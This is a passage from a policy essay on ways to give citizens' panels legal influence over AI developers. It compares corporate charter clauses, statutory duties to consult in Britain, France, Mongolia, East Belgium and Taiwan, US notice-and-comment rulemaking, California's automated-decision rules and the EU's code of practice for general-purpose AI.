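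The two officials could have asked for a citizens' panel as well. They had the most bargaining power before the restructuring was complete, while OpenAI still needed them not to block it. They would have another chance if the Foundation wanted to give up more of its control.

### Three clauses for a citizens' panel

A panel needs some legal existence before a company can have legal duties to it. The simplest method is to copy Anthropic's Class T share. The company would issue one "Class P" share, with no economic value, to an independent trust whose rules oblige it to vote as the panel directs. The trust would need its own money, as the trust that funds Meta's Oversight Board has, and a permanent panel to direct it.

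Owning the share also largely settles who can sue. Courts treat a certificate as a contract between a company and its shareholders, so the trust could sue as a shareholder, while a panel with no shares would struggle to bring a case. Section 367's ownership threshold wouldn't block the trust's suit, because it applies only to suits over the balancing duty, not to those over a plain breach of the certificate.

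#### The panel elects a director

> The holder of the Class P share elects one director, whom the citizens' panel chooses, and may remove that director at any time.

If the company refused to seat the director, the trust could ask Delaware's Court of Chancery to rule on who the lawful directors were. Such cases are routine, and a judge can decide them quickly. To repeal the clause, the company would need a board resolution, a majority of the general vote and the consent of the Class P share, because the repeal would harm that share's rights. The drafters should extend this consent requirement to mergers. Otherwise the company could merge into a shell company whose certificate omitted the clause, which Delaware courts have allowed where the wording didn't forbid it.

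The clause would be hard to remove, but one director on a board of seven can easily be outvoted. The certificate could give that director three votes or a seat on the safety committee, though either would make founders less willing to agree. A deeper problem is that directors owe their duties to the company and its shareholders as a whole, whoever elected them. The panel could replace a director who disappointed it, but it couldn't order one to vote against a release. The director also couldn't share confidential test results with the panel without the company's permission, so the panel would often have to judge the director with less information than the director had.

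#### The panel must approve any weakening of the safety framework

> The company may not raise a risk threshold, drop a required test or remove a promised safeguard from its safety framework unless the holder of the Class P share approves.

Start-up investors often hold similar vetoes over the sale of the company or the issue of new shares, so company lawyers know the form. If the board weakened the framework without seeking consent, any shareholder could ask a court to block the change, and the trust would be the obvious one to do so. Repeal would need the same three consents as before.

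Disputes would be over the meaning of "weaken". If a developer replaced a test that its models keep failing with a newer one that they pass, it would call the change an improvement, and it might be right. Under a workable clause, every change would go to the panel unless an outside evaluator certified that the new version was at least as strict. The board could make an urgent change for perhaps 30 days while the panel considered it.

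Even then, the company could interpret the text more loosely without changing it. A promise of "appropriate safeguards", for example, would let it weaken its safeguards considerably. The clause also does nothing about risks the framework never covered, which at some companies might include internal deployment. Its value depends on how good the company's promises are when the clause takes effect, and a founder who expected to accept the clause might well weaken the framework first.

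#### The board must adopt the panel's findings or publish reasons

> Within 60 days of receiving a recommendation from the citizens' panel, the board must adopt it or publish its reasons for rejecting it.

This is a duty to respond, and it is by far the easiest of the three for a company to accept. If the board missed the deadline, a shareholder could ask a court to order it to publish its reasons. But the court wouldn't judge whether the reasons were good, so "the board considered the recommendation and judged it premature" might be enough. The drafters could turn the duty into a default by adding that a recommendation takes effect unless the board rejects it by day 60.

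The clause would be fairly easy to repeal unless it named the Class P share as the holder of the right to an answer. The company might offer to put the clause in the bylaws, the internal rules that rank below the certificate. A panel should refuse, because many certificates let the board rewrite the bylaws without a shareholder vote.

A company could answer a panel in its public benefit report. Delaware law already requires public benefit corporations to report to shareholders at least every two years on how well they have served their purpose, and the certificate of incorporation can require them to publish that report and to use an outside body's standard for it. Anthropic plans to publish its report every year, and the 2026 edition ends with commentary from the Trust, so adding a chapter that answers a panel would be a small change.

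### Why founders would have to agree

These clauses can be added to a certificate only with the consent of the people who control the company. At Anthropic, any amendment starts with the board, where the Trust chooses the majority, and then goes to a vote in which the founders hold 50.1%. Together, the founders and the Trust's directors can add a citizens' panel without any other investor's consent, but either group can block it. Public shareholders can neither start the process nor stop it, and Anthropic warned them in its filing that they would generally be unable to affect the outcome of any vote.

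That makes the objection that investors would never accept such an arrangement look weak. They bought $81.3 billion of stock in a company where they can't outvote the founders and don't choose most of the board. Lichtenberg reports that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares. One more share with a narrow power over safety rules would be a small addition to a structure like Anthropic's. Founders still lack a reason to want it, and the best time to give them one is probably when they need something, such as a government's consent to a restructuring.

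Legal power is also limited when the people with practical power refuse to accept its use. OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, and did so in November 2023. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that he was back four days later, after a revolt by employees and pressure from investors, and that most of the directors who had removed him were on their way out. A citizens' panel that blocked a release might face the same reaction from staff whose wealth depended on the company's shares. But a panel that deliberated and gave its reasons in public would be harder to portray as plotting a coup than the 2023 board, which explained itself very badly.

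The route is even narrower at developers that belong to larger companies. Google's AI work is part of Alphabet, where the founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half the votes. Mark Zuckerberg has a larger majority at Meta. Neither company is a public benefit corporation. Elon Musk controls SpaceX, which has owned xAI since February 2026. SpaceX is a Texas company, so the Delaware rules don't apply to it. xAI began in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation but had dropped that status by May 2024, with no public announcement.

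A parent company could put the panel's clause in the certificate of its AI subsidiary instead. The Class P share would make the clause hard to repeal there too, but the parent could avoid it by moving the researchers, the chips and the next model to a different subsidiary. Parents have also been reluctant to give up even some control over their AI subsidiaries. DeepMind, the British laboratory that Google bought in 2014, spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, but Google ended the talks in 2021 without granting it.

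### The case for leaving it to the board

Defenders of the existing arrangements can reply that a board sees confidential facts and can act within a day. Section 141 lets directors meet by telephone, or decide without a meeting if they all consent by email. If a tester found the day before a model's release that it would help users attack a power grid, a board or safety committee could stop the release within hours. The Swiss panel, by comparison, needed two weekends to agree on its recommendations.

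The reply is right for a decision of that kind, and a panel that insisted on being consulted would do harm. The reply is much weaker against the second clause. Companies revise their safety frameworks over weeks or months, and they can describe a proposed threshold to a panel without revealing how the model works. A panel can also decide months in advance what its director should look for. The director then attends the emergency meeting with the other directors, sees the same test results and votes the same day.

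Secrecy is a harder problem. Anthropic's trustees and the chair of OpenAI's committee already get private information without working for the companies, so outsiders can be trusted with some of it. But 40 people chosen by lottery are more likely to leak it than five trustees with long careers to protect. At a listed company, news of a delayed model could also move the share price, which would make every panel member an insider, barred by law from trading on the news. The company could show the full results to a few members and let them brief the rest, but the others would then have to vote partly on trust.

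## Statutory duties to consult the public and answer it

A legislature can bind a company without its founders' agreement. It can require a decision maker to consult the public before deciding, and can also require a response to what the public says. Governments have had such duties for decades, and courts have worked out in some detail what they require. Nearly all of these duties fall on public bodies, so their effect on an AI developer depends on the law or regulation that results from the consultation.

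### What an English court will enforce

English judges apply four tests, known as the Gunning principles after a 1985 case about school closures in the London borough of Brent. UK Human Rights Blog's *Consultation duty gets to the Supreme Court* (2014) points out that the country's highest court had never approved them until it decided Moseley v Haringey in October 2014. Suppose a British regulator is planning a rule on when developers may release a model:

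- It must consult while the proposal is still at a formative stage. If it has already settled the rule with the developers in private, it fails.
- It must give enough reasons for people to consider the proposal intelligently. A summary that leaves out the test results behind the rule might fail.
- It must allow adequate time to consider and reply.
- It must conscientiously take the replies into account before it decides.

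The last test is the hardest to enforce. A regulator fulfils its duty if it reads every reply and records why it disagrees with all of them.

The court decided the Moseley case mostly on the second. Haringey, another London borough, had to design its own scheme of council tax relief after central government cut the funding. The scheme affected over 36,000 people, according to Monckton Chambers' *Supreme Court gives judgment in landmark consultation case* (2014). Haringey consulted on a single option, a cut in relief of between 18% and 22% for all claimants, as UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2014) explains. The consultation presented this as the inevitable result of the funding cut. But the council could have raised council tax, spent less on services or drawn on its reserves, according to Legal Action Group's *R (Moseley) v Haringey LBC [2014] UKSC 56*. The court held that the council should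 have briefly mentioned such alternatives and said why it had rejected them.

When a public body breaches the duty, the court usually quashes the decision, and the body must consult again before deciding afresh. Moseley won, but the judges only declared the consultation unlawful. The scheme had been running for eighteen months, and they thought a new consultation would be disproportionate. Since 2015 a statute has also required judges, in most cases, to refuse a remedy if the outcome would very probably have been much the same without the breach.

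A government can also reach the same decision after a second consultation. In 2003 the British government promised "the fullest public consultation" before it backed any new nuclear power stations. It backed them in 2006, after a consultation that gave little information on what they would cost or where the waste would go. Greenpeace sued, and in 2007 the High Court ruled that the process had been unfair. Ministers then held a proper consultation, and in January 2008 they again backed new nuclear power stations.

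Greenpeace still got a court to enforce a promise to consult, which no AI user could do under Facebook's voting clause or Anthropic's Trust. No statute required ministers to hold that consultation, but English judges will often hold a public body to a clear commitment to consult. A campaign group with a real interest in the subject can bring such a case if it does so within about three months. The rule covers public functions, though, so it would not normally apply to a developer that promised to consult its users before a release.

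The Gunning principles also don't require a citizens' panel. A department can meet all four by publishing a document online and reading the responses, which come mostly from people and organisations with a stake in the decision. A few legislatures have gone further and written deliberation into law.

### France: a debate before every bioethics law

Since 2011, France has required a national public debate before any reform of its bioethics laws. The national ethics committee, the CCNE, runs these debates. According to its *Rapport de synthèse* (2026), the committee must hold one at least every five years even if no reform is proposed. The public health code requires the debates to include conferences of citizens, who are chosen to reflect the diversity of society, receive training and then publish an opinion.

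The 2026 round included 118 hearings and 330 events with about 20,000 participants, according to CCNE's *Publication du rapport de synthèse* (2026). AI in health care was one of ten themes. Participants mostly welcomed it for diagnosis and for supporting doctors' decisions, as long as a human stayed in control. They worried about hacking, the commercial use of patients' data and dependence on private technology companies. They also thought consent could become a formality if patients couldn't understand the system they were consenting to.

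These views came from people who had chosen to take part, and CCNE warns that they don't represent the population. The separate citizens' panel, made up of 30 people drawn by lot, met in three sessions between February and April. Its two subjects were freely available genetic tests and how to match care to patients' real needs, so it didn't take up AI. The law required a panel to meet, but the ethics committee chose its questions.

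The law is also weak on what happens after the debates. The committee's summary of them makes no recommendations. Parliament's technology assessment office must evaluate that summary, as it did after the previous round (Assemblée nationale, 2019). In December 2026 the committee published its own opinion, which CCNE's *États généraux de la bioéthique 2026* calls a "compass" for the next bioethics law. The panel's views must therefore pass through the summary, the expert committee, the government and both chambers of parliament to become law, and none of these bodies has to explain its decisions to the 30 citizens.

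A mandatory public debate can still lead to a legal duty on AI developers. The 2018 round covered AI and health data, and the bioethics law of August 2021 has an article on medical devices that use machine learning. Doctors who use such a device must make sure the patient knows, and the algorithm's designers must make sure its users can understand how it works. The law took three years, though, and experts had already been asking for much the same thing.

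Parliament can also skip the debate. In 2013 it loosened the rules on embryo research without holding one, and opponents challenged the new law before the Constitutional Council. The Council upheld the law because the duty to hold a debate is in an ordinary statute, which a later statute can depart from. A duty to consult binds ministers and regulators fairly well, but it binds the legislature only if the duty is in the constitution.

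### Mongolia: a poll before constitutional change

Mongolia's parliament must hold a deliberative poll before it considers changing the constitution's main provisions on parliament, the president and the prime minister. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of people answer a questionnaire, spend a weekend discussing the subject with each other and with experts, and then answer the questionnaire again. Parliament created this duty in a law it passed on 9 February 2017. The law also covers some local projects and some planning of public spaces, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Mongolia Holds Its Second Ever National Deliberative Poll*.

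The first poll took place in April 2017. Fishkin and Zandanshatar (2017), in *Deliberative Polling for Constitutional Change in Mongolia*, report that the statistical office selected 1,568 people and interviewed 96% of them. It invited 785 to the capital and 669 came. (The Swiss panel on AI, by comparison, got volunteers from under 3% of the addresses it wrote to.) Two days of discussion changed a lot of minds:

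| Proposal | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| A second chamber of parliament | 61% | 30% |
| A single six-year term for the president | 61.5% | 41% |
| Election of the president by parliament and local councils | 36% | 33% |
| Letting the prime minister appoint and dismiss the cabinet | 57% | 73% |

Parliament was free to ignore the poll. Yet the draft amendment left out the second chamber, which the main opposition party had favoured, and the indirect election of the president, which the ruling party wanted. The ruling party had more than the three-quarters majority it needed to change the constitution alone, so its decision to drop its own proposal is decent evidence that the poll influenced the draft.

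Fishkin developed deliberative polling and Zandanshatar proposed the law, so neither is neutral. The constitutional lawyer Odonkhuu (2017) is much more critical in *Mongolia's (flawed) experiment with deliberative polling in constitutional reform*. He objects that the ruling party chose the themes and every member of the council that ran the poll, that some questions were leading, and that the briefing booklet gave five pages to the case for a new State Control Organization but only one or two to each of the other issues. Fishkin and Zandanshatar answer that two of the questions he quotes weren't in the questionnaire, and that the booklet set out arguments for and against every proposal side by side.

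In Odonkhuu's best example, participants agreed, unsurprisingly, that senior officials should be more accountable. The parliamentary working group then cited this to support putting the State Control Organization in the constitution, although the council's own report had said that the question was about means and mechanisms, not about setting up a new body. The working group could interpret this vague agreement to suit its purposes, but it had much less room to do so with participants' clear rejection of a second chamber. A panel on AI that wanted its recommendations to bind anyone would do well to make them clear.

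Parliament amended the constitution in 2019, and a second poll in February 2023 led to another amendment. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Deliberative Polling® Leads to New Constitutional Amendment in Mongolia* reports that 82% of participants with an opinion supported a larger parliament, which then grew from 76 seats to 126. This is weaker evidence of the poll's power than the 2017 results, because members of parliament are usually willing to create more seats anyway.

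### East Belgium: a parliament that has to answer

The German-speaking part of Belgium, which has about 80,000 people, has the most complete duty to respond. A law of February 2019 set up a permanent Citizens' Council of residents chosen by lot. According to a 2019 description by the think tank Carnegie, the council picks up to three issues and hands each to a citizens' assembly of up to 50 people, also chosen by lot, which meets at least three times over three months. Parliament must debate the recommendations at least twice. Parliament, the government and the minister responsible must then reply and give reasons for rejecting any recommendation. The council then monitors whether the politicians do what they agreed to.

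The legal scholar Clarenne stresses in *The German-language citizens’ dialogue from a legal perspective* that the law gives the assemblies new procedural rights against parliament but no power to make decisions. Parliament has nonetheless adopted 41 recommendations from the first four assemblies, in whole or in modified form, according to *Citizens' Dialogue in East Belgium with impact*. The first assembly, on health care, made 14 recommendations, seven of which had some effect. For instance, it asked for lower training costs for nursing students, and the government created scholarships for students entering occupations that are short of staff.

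The council also has the rare power to start an assembly without waiting for a minister to propose a bill. For the first assembly, residents sent in close to 30 suggestions and the council chose among them, according to *The Ostbelgien Model*. A similar council for AI could take up a topic such as internal deployment even when the government would rather not discuss it.

It helps that the stakes are modest in cases like a nurse's scholarship. It is hard to know how good the replies would be if the outcome threatened a company worth a trillion dollars.

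### The French climate convention: a promise without a law

In 2019 France tried a more ambitious process than any of these laws require, but it had no statutory basis. After the yellow-vest protests, which began over a fuel tax, President Macron asked 150 people drawn by lot to work out how France could cut its greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030, in a socially just way. He promised that their proposals would go "without filter" to a referendum, to a vote in parliament or directly into regulations.

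France's Citizens' Convention on Climate met from October 2019 to June 2020 and produced 149 proposals. Macron accepted 146. He rejected a speed limit of 110 km/h on motorways, a 4% tax on large dividends and a new preamble to the constitution. Ministries, lobbyists and parliament then influenced what happened to the rest. For example, the citizens had wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train could make the journey in under four hours, but the climate law of August 2021 set the limit at two and a half hours.

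Estimates of how much of the programme became law differ. The environmental news site Reporterre found in spring 2021 that the government had taken up about 10% of the proposals unaltered. The government's figure was far higher because it included measures adopted in part. In February 2021, the members rated the government's handling of their proposals at an average of 3.3 out of ten.

The members could do nothing else about it, because Macron's promise was political and no court would enforce it. A law like East Belgium's wouldn't have saved the four-hour rule, but it would have required ministers to give the members a reasoned answer on each proposal. The promise of "without filter" would also have been less tempting to make. The gap between East Belgium's seven out of 14 and Reporterre's 10% doesn't show that the legal duty made the difference. East Belgium's figure counts proposals that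 "had some effect", while Reporterre's counts only those that survived unaltered, which is a much harder test. Climate policy also has more powerful opponents than nursing scholarships do.

### Taiwan: from panel to statute in 111 days

Taiwan's deliberation on scam advertising is the best example of a panel whose conclusions came to bind technology companies. In early 2024, fake investment advertisements, many with deepfaked celebrities, were widespread on Taiwanese social media. The digital ministry, then under Audrey Tang, sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers and chose about 450 volunteers who mirrored the population. On 23 March they met online for a day in groups of about ten. They strongly supported making platforms verify advertisers' identities and share liability for losses when they don't.

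Parliament passed an anti-fraud law on 12 July, 111 days later. Under it, large platforms such as Facebook and Google must:

- verify the identity of advertisers;
- show who paid for an advertisement, and whether it uses deepfakes;
- take scam advertisements down within 24 hours of an official notice;
- share liability for victims' losses if they fail in these duties.

In May 2025 the ministry used the law to fine Meta NT$1 million, about $33,000, for advertisements that didn't disclose who was behind them, and within weeks it fined the company another NT$15 million. Meta can afford both fines, but liability to victims could cost it much more.

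The panel probably deserves less credit than this timetable suggests. Taiwan had already imposed similar duties on investment advertising in 2023, and the government was preparing a wider law when the panel met. Public anger about scams was intense, and the platforms had little support in parliament. The deliberation seems to have added evidence that a cross-section of the public would accept strict rules on online speech, which made it harder to attack the bill as censorship.

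No law obliged the Taiwanese government to hold the panel or to answer it. The government moved fast because the people who convened the panel wanted a law and could push for one. France, which has the legal duty, needed three years. A statute can guarantee that a deliberation takes place and that somebody replies, but not that ministers will act quickly.

### Britain: 11,520 responses on copyright and AI

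The British government ran an ordinary consultation, with no panel, on whether developers may train models on copyrighted work without permission. It was open from 17 December 2024 to 25 February 2025 and set out four options: leave the law alone, require licences in all cases, create a broad exception for AI training, or create an exception from which copyright holders could opt out. Ministers said they preferred the opt-out exception.

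It went badly for them. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counts 11,520 responses, most of them reflecting the views of copyright holders and the creative industries. Among those who used the online form, 3% supported the government's preferred option. Slaughter and May's *UK government opts out of its previously preferred proposal on copyright* (2026) reports that 88% wanted licences in all cases, and that ministers had by then admitted it was a mistake to state a preference. (It wasn't unlawful. A public body may have a favourite as long as it is still open to persuasion, and this consultation described the alternatives, which Haringey's had not.)

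The consultation led the government to drop the opt-out plan in March 2026, but not to adopt the licensing plan. The government said it would gather more evidence and wouldn't change copyright law until it was confident that reform would work. For now, Britain has the first option, leaving the law alone, which 7% of the online respondents had chosen.

The 88% is a very poor measure of public opinion because many responses repeated template letters that campaigners had circulated. As in Facebook's votes, the people who took part were the ones who cared most. A citizens' panel, whose members would have had to listen to both a developer and a novelist, might have reached a different view, or the same view with more authority.

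Parliament created one real duty to respond when the House of Lords held up a data bill over copyright until the government agreed to publish a report and an economic assessment. Wilkins (2026), in *Report on copyright and artificial intelligence presented to UK Parliament*, notes that the resulting Act gave ministers nine months from 19 June 2025. They published on 18 March 2026, the last day allowed, and might well have taken longer without the deadline. But the duty was only to report, and ministers could meet it by writing that they needed more evidence.

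For developers very little changed. The government's own report observes that companies often train their models in countries with more permissive rules.

### What such a duty could do to a developer

A British AI law might require the minister, before making any regulation on the release of frontier models, to convene a citizens' panel, show it the realistic options and answer each of its recommendations within 60 days. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) called in September for an AI Bill and a new regulator with strong sanctions, so there may soon be a bill that could include such a clause.

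The clause would bind the minister. If the minister skipped the panel or hid the alternatives from it, a campaign group could go to court and probably win. A developer would have no new duties until the regulation took effect, and would then have to obey it whatever the panel had recommended. For example, if a panel asked for a ban on releasing models that help with cyberattacks, the minister could reply that voluntary testing is enough, and both the minister and the developer would be within the law.

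Developers could also use the clause to challenge new safety rules they dislike. They have more money for lawyers than most campaign groups, and they can argue that the panel had too little time or one-sided information. American companies often bring similar challenges to the way federal agencies handle public comments. If the court quashes the rule, the company is free of it until the government has consulted again, which could take a year. A more elaborate duty to consult gives the government more chances to make mistakes that a company can challenge. A sensible drafter would let the court keep a safety rule in force while the minister corrects the flaws in the consultation.

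A duty to consult before regulating has no effect if the government never proposes to regulate, and governments that negotiate with AI companies in private often don't. France addresses this by requiring a consultation every five years, but that is far too long for AI. East Belgium's permanent council is a better solution. The law could also require the minister to convene a panel within, say, 30 days of a government tester reporting a dangerous new capability.

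A legislature could also impose the duty on companies directly, as Britain did for power stations. Under the Planning Act 2008, a company that wanted to build a nationally important power station had to consult local people before applying for permission, take account of what they said and submit a report showing how it had done so. If it consulted badly, officials could refuse to consider its application. EDF, the French energy company, held several rounds of consultation for its nuclear plants at Hinkley Point and Sizewell. The duty worked because the company needed permission to build. An AI developer that needs no permission to release a model would face a fine at most, unless the law also required a licence.

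Under the power station rules, companies consulted more and more defensively, and the average time they spent preparing an application rose from 14 months in 2013 to 27 months in 2021. In 2025 Parliament voted to abolish the consultation requirement. A frontier developer can release several generations of models in 27 months, so a duty to consult before each release would either cause enormous delays or become a formality. A duty to consult before changing the safety framework would be better, because those changes are less frequent.

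## Notice-and-comment rulemaking

The US Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires most federal agencies to publish proposed rules, take comments from anyone, and answer the significant ones. This procedure is called notice-and-comment. The resulting rule binds companies directly, and a court can block it if the agency ignored an important objection. A citizens' panel could submit its report as a comment, but at present the report would have no more legal weight than a letter from a trade association.

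### From statute to rule

Suppose a federal agency wants to stop developers from releasing voice assistants that pass themselves off as human. It would normally go through six steps:

1. Congress gives the agency the power to act. As Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, explain, courts now want clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides a question of major economic or political significance. They conclude that no existing agency has general authority over what frontier models can do.
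2. The agency drafts the rule. If the rule is significant, a White House office reviews it for up to 90 days.
3. The agency publishes the proposal. Section 553, in the U.S. Code's *Rule making*, requires it to cite its legal authority and link to a plain-language summary of at most 100 words.
4. Anyone may comment, usually for 30 to 60 days, though a complex rule may need 180.
5. The agency considers the comments, revises the rule, sends it through White House review again and publishes it with an explanation. It normally takes effect at least 30 days later.
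6. Someone whom the rule harms asks a court to set it aside, perhaps because the agency exceeded its powers or acted arbitrarily.

The procedure covers general rules. Refusing a licence for a particular model would be a decision about a single case, which an agency could usually make without inviting public comments. Comments, and any panel, would therefore influence the criteria for release much more than the decision about any one model.

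### How a comment gains force

Section 553 itself requires little. The agency must consider the comments it receives and attach a "concise general statement" of the rule's basis and purpose. *Ohio v. EPA and the Future of APA Arbitrariness Review*, a post on the administrative law blog Notice & Comment, points out that the Act doesn't explicitly say that agencies must respond to comments. Judges, mostly in the lower courts, developed that duty from the ban on arbitrary decisions.

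*Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024) shows that an unanswered comment can lead a court to suspend a rule. The agency (EPA) had proposed to reject 23 states' plans for limiting ozone pollution that drifts into neighbouring states, and to impose a single federal plan instead. It decided which pollution controls were cost-effective by assuming that all 23 states would take part. Commenters warned that the answer might change if some states dropped out. In its final rule, EPA said only that the plan would continue unchanged for whichever states remained, and courts eventually removed 12 of the 23. A five-justice majority of the US Supreme Court held that EPA had given no reasoned response to the warning, and suspended the rule for the states and companies that had asked.

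Four justices dissented, and the order applied only while the case continued. But a developer could use the precedent. If the voice-assistant agency based its permitted error rate on tests in English and ignored a comment that the tests don't work in Spanish, a court might suspend the whole rule.

Comments are better at blocking a rule than at strengthening one. When a comment asks for stricter limits and the agency gives a sensible reason for refusing, a court will rarely intervene. If the agency hasn't proposed anything, Section 553 lets people petition it to make a rule, though this can be slow. In 1999 several organisations petitioned EPA to limit greenhouse gases from new cars. EPA refused in 2003, and it took until 2007 for the Supreme Court to hold that EPA's reasons had no basis in the statute.

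### Putting a citizens' panel into the record

A campaign group couldn't get a judge to order an agency to hold a panel, because courts generally may not make agencies add procedures that Congress hasn't required. The US Supreme Court held this in *Vermont Yankee Nuclear Power Corp. v. NRDC* (1978), reversing an appeals court that had overturned a rule on the environmental effects of nuclear fuel and waste. The appeals court had found the agency's procedures inadequate, even though the agency had done everything the Administrative Procedure Act required and more. Agencies may still choose to add procedures, and Congress may require them.

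Nuclear regulation also provides a model for a panel required by Congress. By law, an advisory committee of experts reviewed every application to build a reactor, and its report became part of the official record. Congress could give a citizens' panel the same role in AI rulemaking. The panel would need to write clearly, because the Supreme Court also rejected the appeals court's demand that the nuclear committee redo a report so that a layman could understand it.

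A public panel could contribute to a rulemaking in two ways without a new law. In the first, a university or foundation could run the panel and submit its report as a comment, which needs nobody's permission. The agency would have to answer any significant points in the report but could treat the rest as it treats other opinions.

Or the agency could commission the panel itself, publish the report beside its proposal, invite comments on it and promise to answer each recommendation. If it put that promise in a binding procedural rule, courts would generally enforce it. The drawback is more paperwork. Federal law on advisory committees would probably require a charter, balanced membership and mostly open meetings. Another law requires White House approval before an agency asks ten or more people the same questions, as a recruitment questionnaire would. Mark and Scher say that approval process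 can take up to 208 days, but the stages they list add up to 268. With a permanent panel, the agency would not have to repeat these steps for each proposed rule.

The panel's reasons would matter as much as its conclusions, because an agency can't base a rule on factors that Congress didn't intend it to consider. Suppose the statute covers only fraud, and the panel wants to ban human-sounding assistants because they make people lonelier. The agency couldn't adopt the ban for that reason, and a developer who challenged it in court would probably win. The organisers should therefore explain the statute to the members before they deliberate.

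Members of a panel that the agency ignored would probably have no right to sue, because federal courts require a concrete injury and feeling slighted is not enough. A group representing people whom voice assistants had deceived would have a better chance, and it could use the panel's unanswered report as evidence.

### Mass comments, machine comments and simulated people

Agencies don't count comments as votes, and a count would be a poor measure of public opinion. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received over 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules, which it later carried out. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies had produced about 8.5 million supporting repeal, and a college student who opposed it had produced 7.7 million.

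Campaigners at that time relied heavily on templates, which made the fakes easier to spot. In 2019 Max Weiss, a student at Harvard, used a language model to write about 1,000 distinct comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme. They made up more than half of all the comments, and people who tried to tell them from genuine ones did no better than chance. Weiss then told the government and withdrew them. Models are now far better, and the number of plausible technical objections they can produce may be a more serious problem than fake supporters. An agency can use AI to sort these objections, but if it misses a good one it risks the same treatment as EPA.

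A panel's organisers have met its members, so they know the members are real people. An agency can cite the panel's report as evidence of what ordinary people think once they have studied the subject. The agency would still have to answer the technical comments.

AI could also take the place of the panel's members. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) tested a system in which an AI agent interviews a person and then speaks for that person in a discussion with other agents, while another model drafts the policy. In a trial with 746 Americans, each task was to divide a budget among four AI safety priorities. Participants rated their satisfaction at 6.9 out of 10 when an agent represented them, 6.1 when a single model interviewed them and wrote the policy alone, and 7.6 when they spoke for themselves. Even when participants spoke for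 themselves, the other four speakers were AI agents, so the trial did not compare the system with a real citizens' panel.

The simulations in the same paper are more concerning. Over 5,947 deliberations, the researchers measured how closely the final budget matched what each simulated person wanted. People got more of what they wanted if they told their agents to write longer messages, cooperate less or state their preferences in numbers. Agents that spoke later also had more influence. So did agents running on Claude, while those running on Mistral's model had less. In an earlier test, where the agents wrote policies in words, they agreed so readily that every discussion ended at the first opportunity.

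An agency could put such results in the record, but an opponent would ask why the outcome depended on which company's model it used, and the agency would need a good answer. Anthis and colleagues recommend using their system to amplify human input rather than replace it. In rulemaking, its best use is probably to show members of a human panel which arguments they have missed.

### California's rules on automated decisions

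The California Privacy Protection Agency wrote the state's rules on automated decision-making under a power that voters gave it in a 2020 ballot measure. State procedure is stricter than federal procedure about responding to comments. At the hearing recorded in the agency's *Public Comment Session* (2025), officials said they would respond to all comments, including spoken ones.

Most of the dates below come from the California Privacy Protection Agency's *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology*. The comment counts come from WSGR Data Advisor's *CPPA Board Grapples with Public Concerns* (2025) and the National Law Review's *California Privacy Regulator Moves to Finalize Long-Awaited CCPA Regulations*.

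| Date | Step | Response |
|---|---|---|
| February–March 2023 | Early call for comments | Written comments |
| May 2024 | Three public sessions on draft rules | Informal feedback |
| 22 November 2024 – 19 February 2025 | Formal proposal and two hearings | 630 comments, 1,664 pages |
| 9 May – 2 June 2025 | Comments on a revised text | 70 commenters, over 575 pages |
| 24 July 2025 | Board adopts the rules | |
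| 22 September 2025 | State legal office approves them | |
| 1 January 2026 | Rules take effect | |

Businesses don't have to follow the part of the CPPA's regulations that covers automated decisions until 1 January 2027, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CPPA automated decision-making regulations*. That is nearly four years after the agency's early call for comments.

The California Privacy Protection Agency changed its proposed rules a great deal after the first formal comment round. Its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* lists the changes over several pages. The agency deleted its definitions of "artificial intelligence" and "deepfake", removed generative models from the section on when a business must assess risks, and no longer required a company's board to certify its cybersecurity audit. It made no substantive changes after the second round.

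People can now opt out only where technology will "replace or substantially replace" human decision-making, as IAPP's *CPPA Board finalizes long-awaited ADMT, risk assessment rules* reports. An earlier draft also covered technology that helped a person decide. In *CA Privacy Agency OKs Watered Down Algorithmic Regulations*, Consumer Watchdog fears that a company could escape the rule by having an employee nominally approve the machine's decisions. It blames the narrower rule on industry opposition and a letter from the governor. CalChamber (2025), which represents businesses, complained by contrast that the board had "seemingly ignored" some 400 pages of comments and the governor's suggestions.

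Both complaints have some merit, since the first round moved the rules a long way towards business and the second hardly moved them. It is hard to tell how much of the first shift came from the comments, because the governor's letter and board member Alastair Mactaggart's doubts pushed in the same direction. A citizens' panel's backing might not have saved the wider opt-out, but the agency would have had to explain in writing why it disagreed with a cross-section of Californians who had studied the question, which is harder than rejecting a campaign group's letter.

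### The EU's code of practice

The European Union used a looser procedure for its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which describes how developers can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Independent experts chaired four working groups. Nearly 1,000 participants, including companies, academics and campaign groups, could comment on three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025. The developers also had separate workshops with the chairs, and some campaigners objected to this privileged access. The final code came out on 10 July 2025, two months late and just over nine months after the opening session. By comparison, California took ten months from formal proposal to final approval.

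The chairs described in general terms how each draft had changed, but they had no legal duty to answer particular comments, and a participant they ignored could not realistically challenge the code in court. Signing the code is also voluntary. Most of the large Western developers signed, but Meta refused and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show that it does in another, harder way, so the code is in effect a weak condition.

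Most participants represented an organisation or had expertise, and none were chosen by lottery. They were well placed to debate how to test a model, but a citizens' panel would have been more useful on how much risk is acceptable, which the safety chapter largely leaves to each developer.

### Ways round the procedure

An American agency that doesn't want to hear from the public has several legal ways to avoid it:

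- Good cause. An agency can skip comments if they would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". Courts read this narrowly, yet Mark and Scher cite a government audit that found a third of federal rules came out without prior notice. One court accepted the excuse for a 2003 rule on pilots' licences that responded to the attacks of September 2001.
- Interim final rules. The rule takes effect first and the public comments afterwards. The Administrative Conference of the United States (1983), which advises agencies on procedure, included this among its recommendations on good cause, provided that an amended rule follows.
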